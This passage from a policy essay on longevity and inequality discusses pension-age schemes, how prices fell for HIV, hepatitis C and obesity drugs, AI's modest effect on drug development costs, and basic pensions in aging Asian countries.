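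Early retirement for a minority is affordable. In the earlier example of people who work from 20 to 65 and die at 85, letting a fifth of them retire three years early on a full pension would raise the contribution rate from 22.2% to 23.2%. Raising the pension age more slowly for everyone costs more and helps the people who live longest the most. Before the March 2026 election, Denmark's Social Democrats proposed raising it by only half a year every five years from 2045, according to the German foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung. Professors would benefit from that as much as cleaners, although unskilled Danish workers live 7.6 years less than academics, according to Copenhagen Business School's *Embed the Arne pension and develop new incentives for Svend*.

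Wealth complicates all these schemes. Danes with large private pensions can stop work early whatever the public pension age is, so raising it mainly keeps people with small savings at work. Duarte and colleagues suggest raising the age at which people can draw private pensions too. They add that narrowing the gap in lifespans would be better than any of these remedies, but that pension rules cannot do it.

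### What decides how quickly a treatment spreads

A patent gives a drug company the sole right to sell its invention for a limited time, usually 20 years from the application. The company can therefore charge far more than the drug costs to make. Whether patients can afford it depends on their insurance or their government. Patients also need a diagnosis and a way to get the drug. Any clinic can hand out a pill, but a treatment that involves removing a patient's cells, altering them and putting them back requires a specialist hospital.

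Unequal take-up is enough to widen the gap in lifespans. Suppose a drug adds five years to the life of anyone who takes it. If 80% of rich people and 40% of poor people take it, the rich gain four years on average and the poor gain two.

The histories of three kinds of drug show how much prices and policies can differ.

| | HIV combination therapy | Sofosbuvir, for hepatitis C | Semaglutide (Wegovy), for obesity |
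|---|---|---|---|
| Came into use in the United States | 1996 | December 2013 | June 2021 |
| Early American price | $10,000–15,000 a year | $84,000 for a 12-week course | $1,349 for four weeks |
| Later, lower price | $350 a year in poor countries (2001), under $45 (2023) | $900 a course in Egypt (2014), later under $100 | $245 a month for Medicare (agreed November 2025) |
| Treatment | Daily pills for life | Daily pills for 12 weeks | Usually a weekly injection, long term |

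HIV drugs became cheap because Indian companies could copy them, as India did not then grant patents on medicines themselves. In 2001 the manufacturer Cipla offered a year's treatment for $350. Even at that price, few people in Africa received treatment until the Global Fund, an international health fund, and the American programme PEPFAR began paying for it on a large scale a few years later. More than 30 million people worldwide were taking HIV drugs by 2024, but millions had died in the years it took effective treatment to reach the poorest countries.

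Sofosbuvir, taken with other drugs, cures most people with hepatitis C. Many American states at first limited it to patients with serious liver damage, because treating everyone would have overwhelmed their budgets. Egypt, which had one of the world's highest infection rates, negotiated a price about 99% lower, and local companies then made cheaper copies. In 2018 and 2019 the government tested about 50 million people and offered free treatment to those infected. The manufacturer's first licences for cheap copies left out some middle-income countries, including China and Brazil.

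Obesity drugs are a closer comparison for a future anti-ageing drug, because people have to keep taking them. At its launch price, Wegovy cost about $17,500 a year, so five years of it cost more than a cure for hepatitis C. American law barred Medicare from covering drugs for weight loss alone, so many older people had to pay for the drug themselves. Its patents in China and India lasted only until March 2026, so copies could reach those countries years before the United States.

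Giving an anti-ageing drug to all of the roughly 60 million Americans over 65 would cost about $176 billion a year if the drug were priced at $245 a month per person. At $45 a year, the price of HIV treatment in poor countries, it would cost less than $3 billion. Whether everyone gets such a drug could therefore depend more on its price than on how well it works.

### Whether AI would make new drugs cheaper

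AI has cut the cost of designing a drug, but design was never the largest expense. Santoro (2026) reports that Insilico Medicine spent about $2.6 million getting from a biological target to a candidate ready for safety tests, roughly a thousandth of what it costs to bring a drug to market.

A higher success rate would save more. Santoro gives average costs of $4 million for a Phase I trial, $13 million for Phase II and at least $20 million for Phase III. At the usual success rates, testing 100 drugs would cost $1.35 billion and 8 would win approval, so each success would cost about $170 million in trials. If AI-designed drugs keep doing as well as in the early results, and do no better than usual in Phase III, about 19 would succeed at a cost of $115 million each. The number of successes would more than double, but the cost of each would fall by only about a third because more drugs would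 go on to the expensive later stages. These averages are too low for the largest trials, but they give an idea of the proportion that would be saved.

Even then, prices may not fall. Once a company has a patented drug, it charges what insurers and governments will pay, whatever the research cost. Competition is more likely to bring prices down. The hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir reached the market at $84,000. Less than four years later, in 2017, a rival company launched a cure with a list price of $26,400, while both drugs were still under patent.

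AI could bring such rivals sooner by making it easier to design a different molecule for the same target. These rivals would still need their own trials, which limits how many companies can compete. Companies could also use AI to avoid competition. The Orphan Drug Act, a 1983 American law, gives drugs for rare diseases extra protection from competitors. Santoro warns that cheap drug design makes it easier to divide a common disease into several rare ones and claim that protection for each.

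### What would have to happen for most people to benefit

If several manufacturers can make a drug and large buyers pool their orders, its price in poor countries should fall by at least 90% within ten years of its approval. HIV drug prices fell that much in five years, and the price of sofosbuvir did in about one, with a single government buying it. Drug companies object that high prices pay for research. This objection to discounts is weak for poor countries, which bring in little revenue anyway, but stronger if rich countries then demand the same discount. Competition between manufacturers would lower prices less for treatments that are expensive to make, such as altered cells.

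Governments may also have to pay for trials that no company would profit from. We expect such trials to find valuable new uses for some cheap old drugs, and at least one did so very quickly. In June 2020, Britain's RECOVERY trial showed that dexamethasone, a steroid in use for decades, cut deaths among COVID-19 patients on ventilators by about a third. Metformin, the diabetes drug that might slow ageing, is another old drug too cheap to repay a company for a large trial. But RECOVERY only had to count deaths within 28 days, whereas a trial of ageing would take years, and taxpayers would bear the cost if it failed.

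If left to the market, AI drug companies will probably neglect diseases that mainly affect the poor. Counting how many of their drugs enter trials for tuberculosis or malaria would test this. Donors can change companies' plans by promising to buy the drugs they develop. In 2009, donors committed $1.5 billion to buy vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia, for poor countries at no more than $3.50 a dose. Critics said much of the money rewarded companies for vaccines they had already developed. Neglecting diseases of the poor would also matter less for old age than for childhood, because heart disease, strokes and cancer kill most older people in poor countries, as in rich ones.

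Prevention needs no new drug. If smoking causes much of the gap in lifespan between rich and poor people, the gap should narrow wherever the poor give up smoking faster than the rich. The American comparison of areas supports this, but only as a correlation. Health campaigns can widen the gap, because educated people are often the first to follow advice. Tobacco taxes may do more to change poorer smokers' habits, but those who keep smoking lose more of their income.

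Finally, even when drugs are cheap, clinics have to find patients and keep treating them. Pills for high blood pressure cost very little, but the World Health Organization estimated in 2023 that only about one in five adults with the condition had it under control. Poor countries have managed to provide lifelong treatment for HIV, but they had large amounts of foreign aid and the programmes concentrated on one disease. A country offering several drugs against ageing to every older person would need far more nurses and clinics, just as its workforce stopped growing.

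### Countries that grow old before they grow rich

About 40% of older people in Asia and the Pacific have no pension, so governments cannot respond to their longer lives by adjusting a retirement age. These people work for as long as they can and then depend on their children. Development Asia reports that 83% of the region's older workers have informal jobs, and that only 34% of its economies provide pensions to everyone above the pension age.

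Families are also getting smaller. Suppose a parent stops working at 65, dies at 75 and needs half of one child's income each year. Over ten years that adds up to five years' income, or 1.25 years' income from each of four children. If the parent lives to 80 and has only two children, each must give up 3.75 years' income, three times as much.

A basic pension paid from taxes could spread this cost and reach people who never had a formal job. Its cost as a share of GDP is

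older people's share of the population × pension as a share of GDP per person

In Thailand, a pension worth 15% of GDP per person for everyone over 65 would have cost about 2.2% of GDP in 2023. By 2050 it would cost 4.4%, because the share of older people will have doubled. That is less than half of what the average OECD country already spends on pensions and related benefits. But the pension would be very modest, and countries with many informal workers find it hard to collect taxes.

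Growth would make such a pension easier to afford, but poorer countries may find it harder to grow as Japan and South Korea did. Hirsch (2026), in *Demographic change, technology change and migration*, argues that automation is encouraging companies to bring factories back to rich countries, just when Africa might otherwise have attracted them. He also notes that American companies account for 71% of the world's research spending on software and internet technology, and Chinese companies for another 15%. If AI profits go mainly to the same two countries, their governments could tax those profits to support their own pensioners, but a farm worker in Laos would get none of that money without foreign aid.
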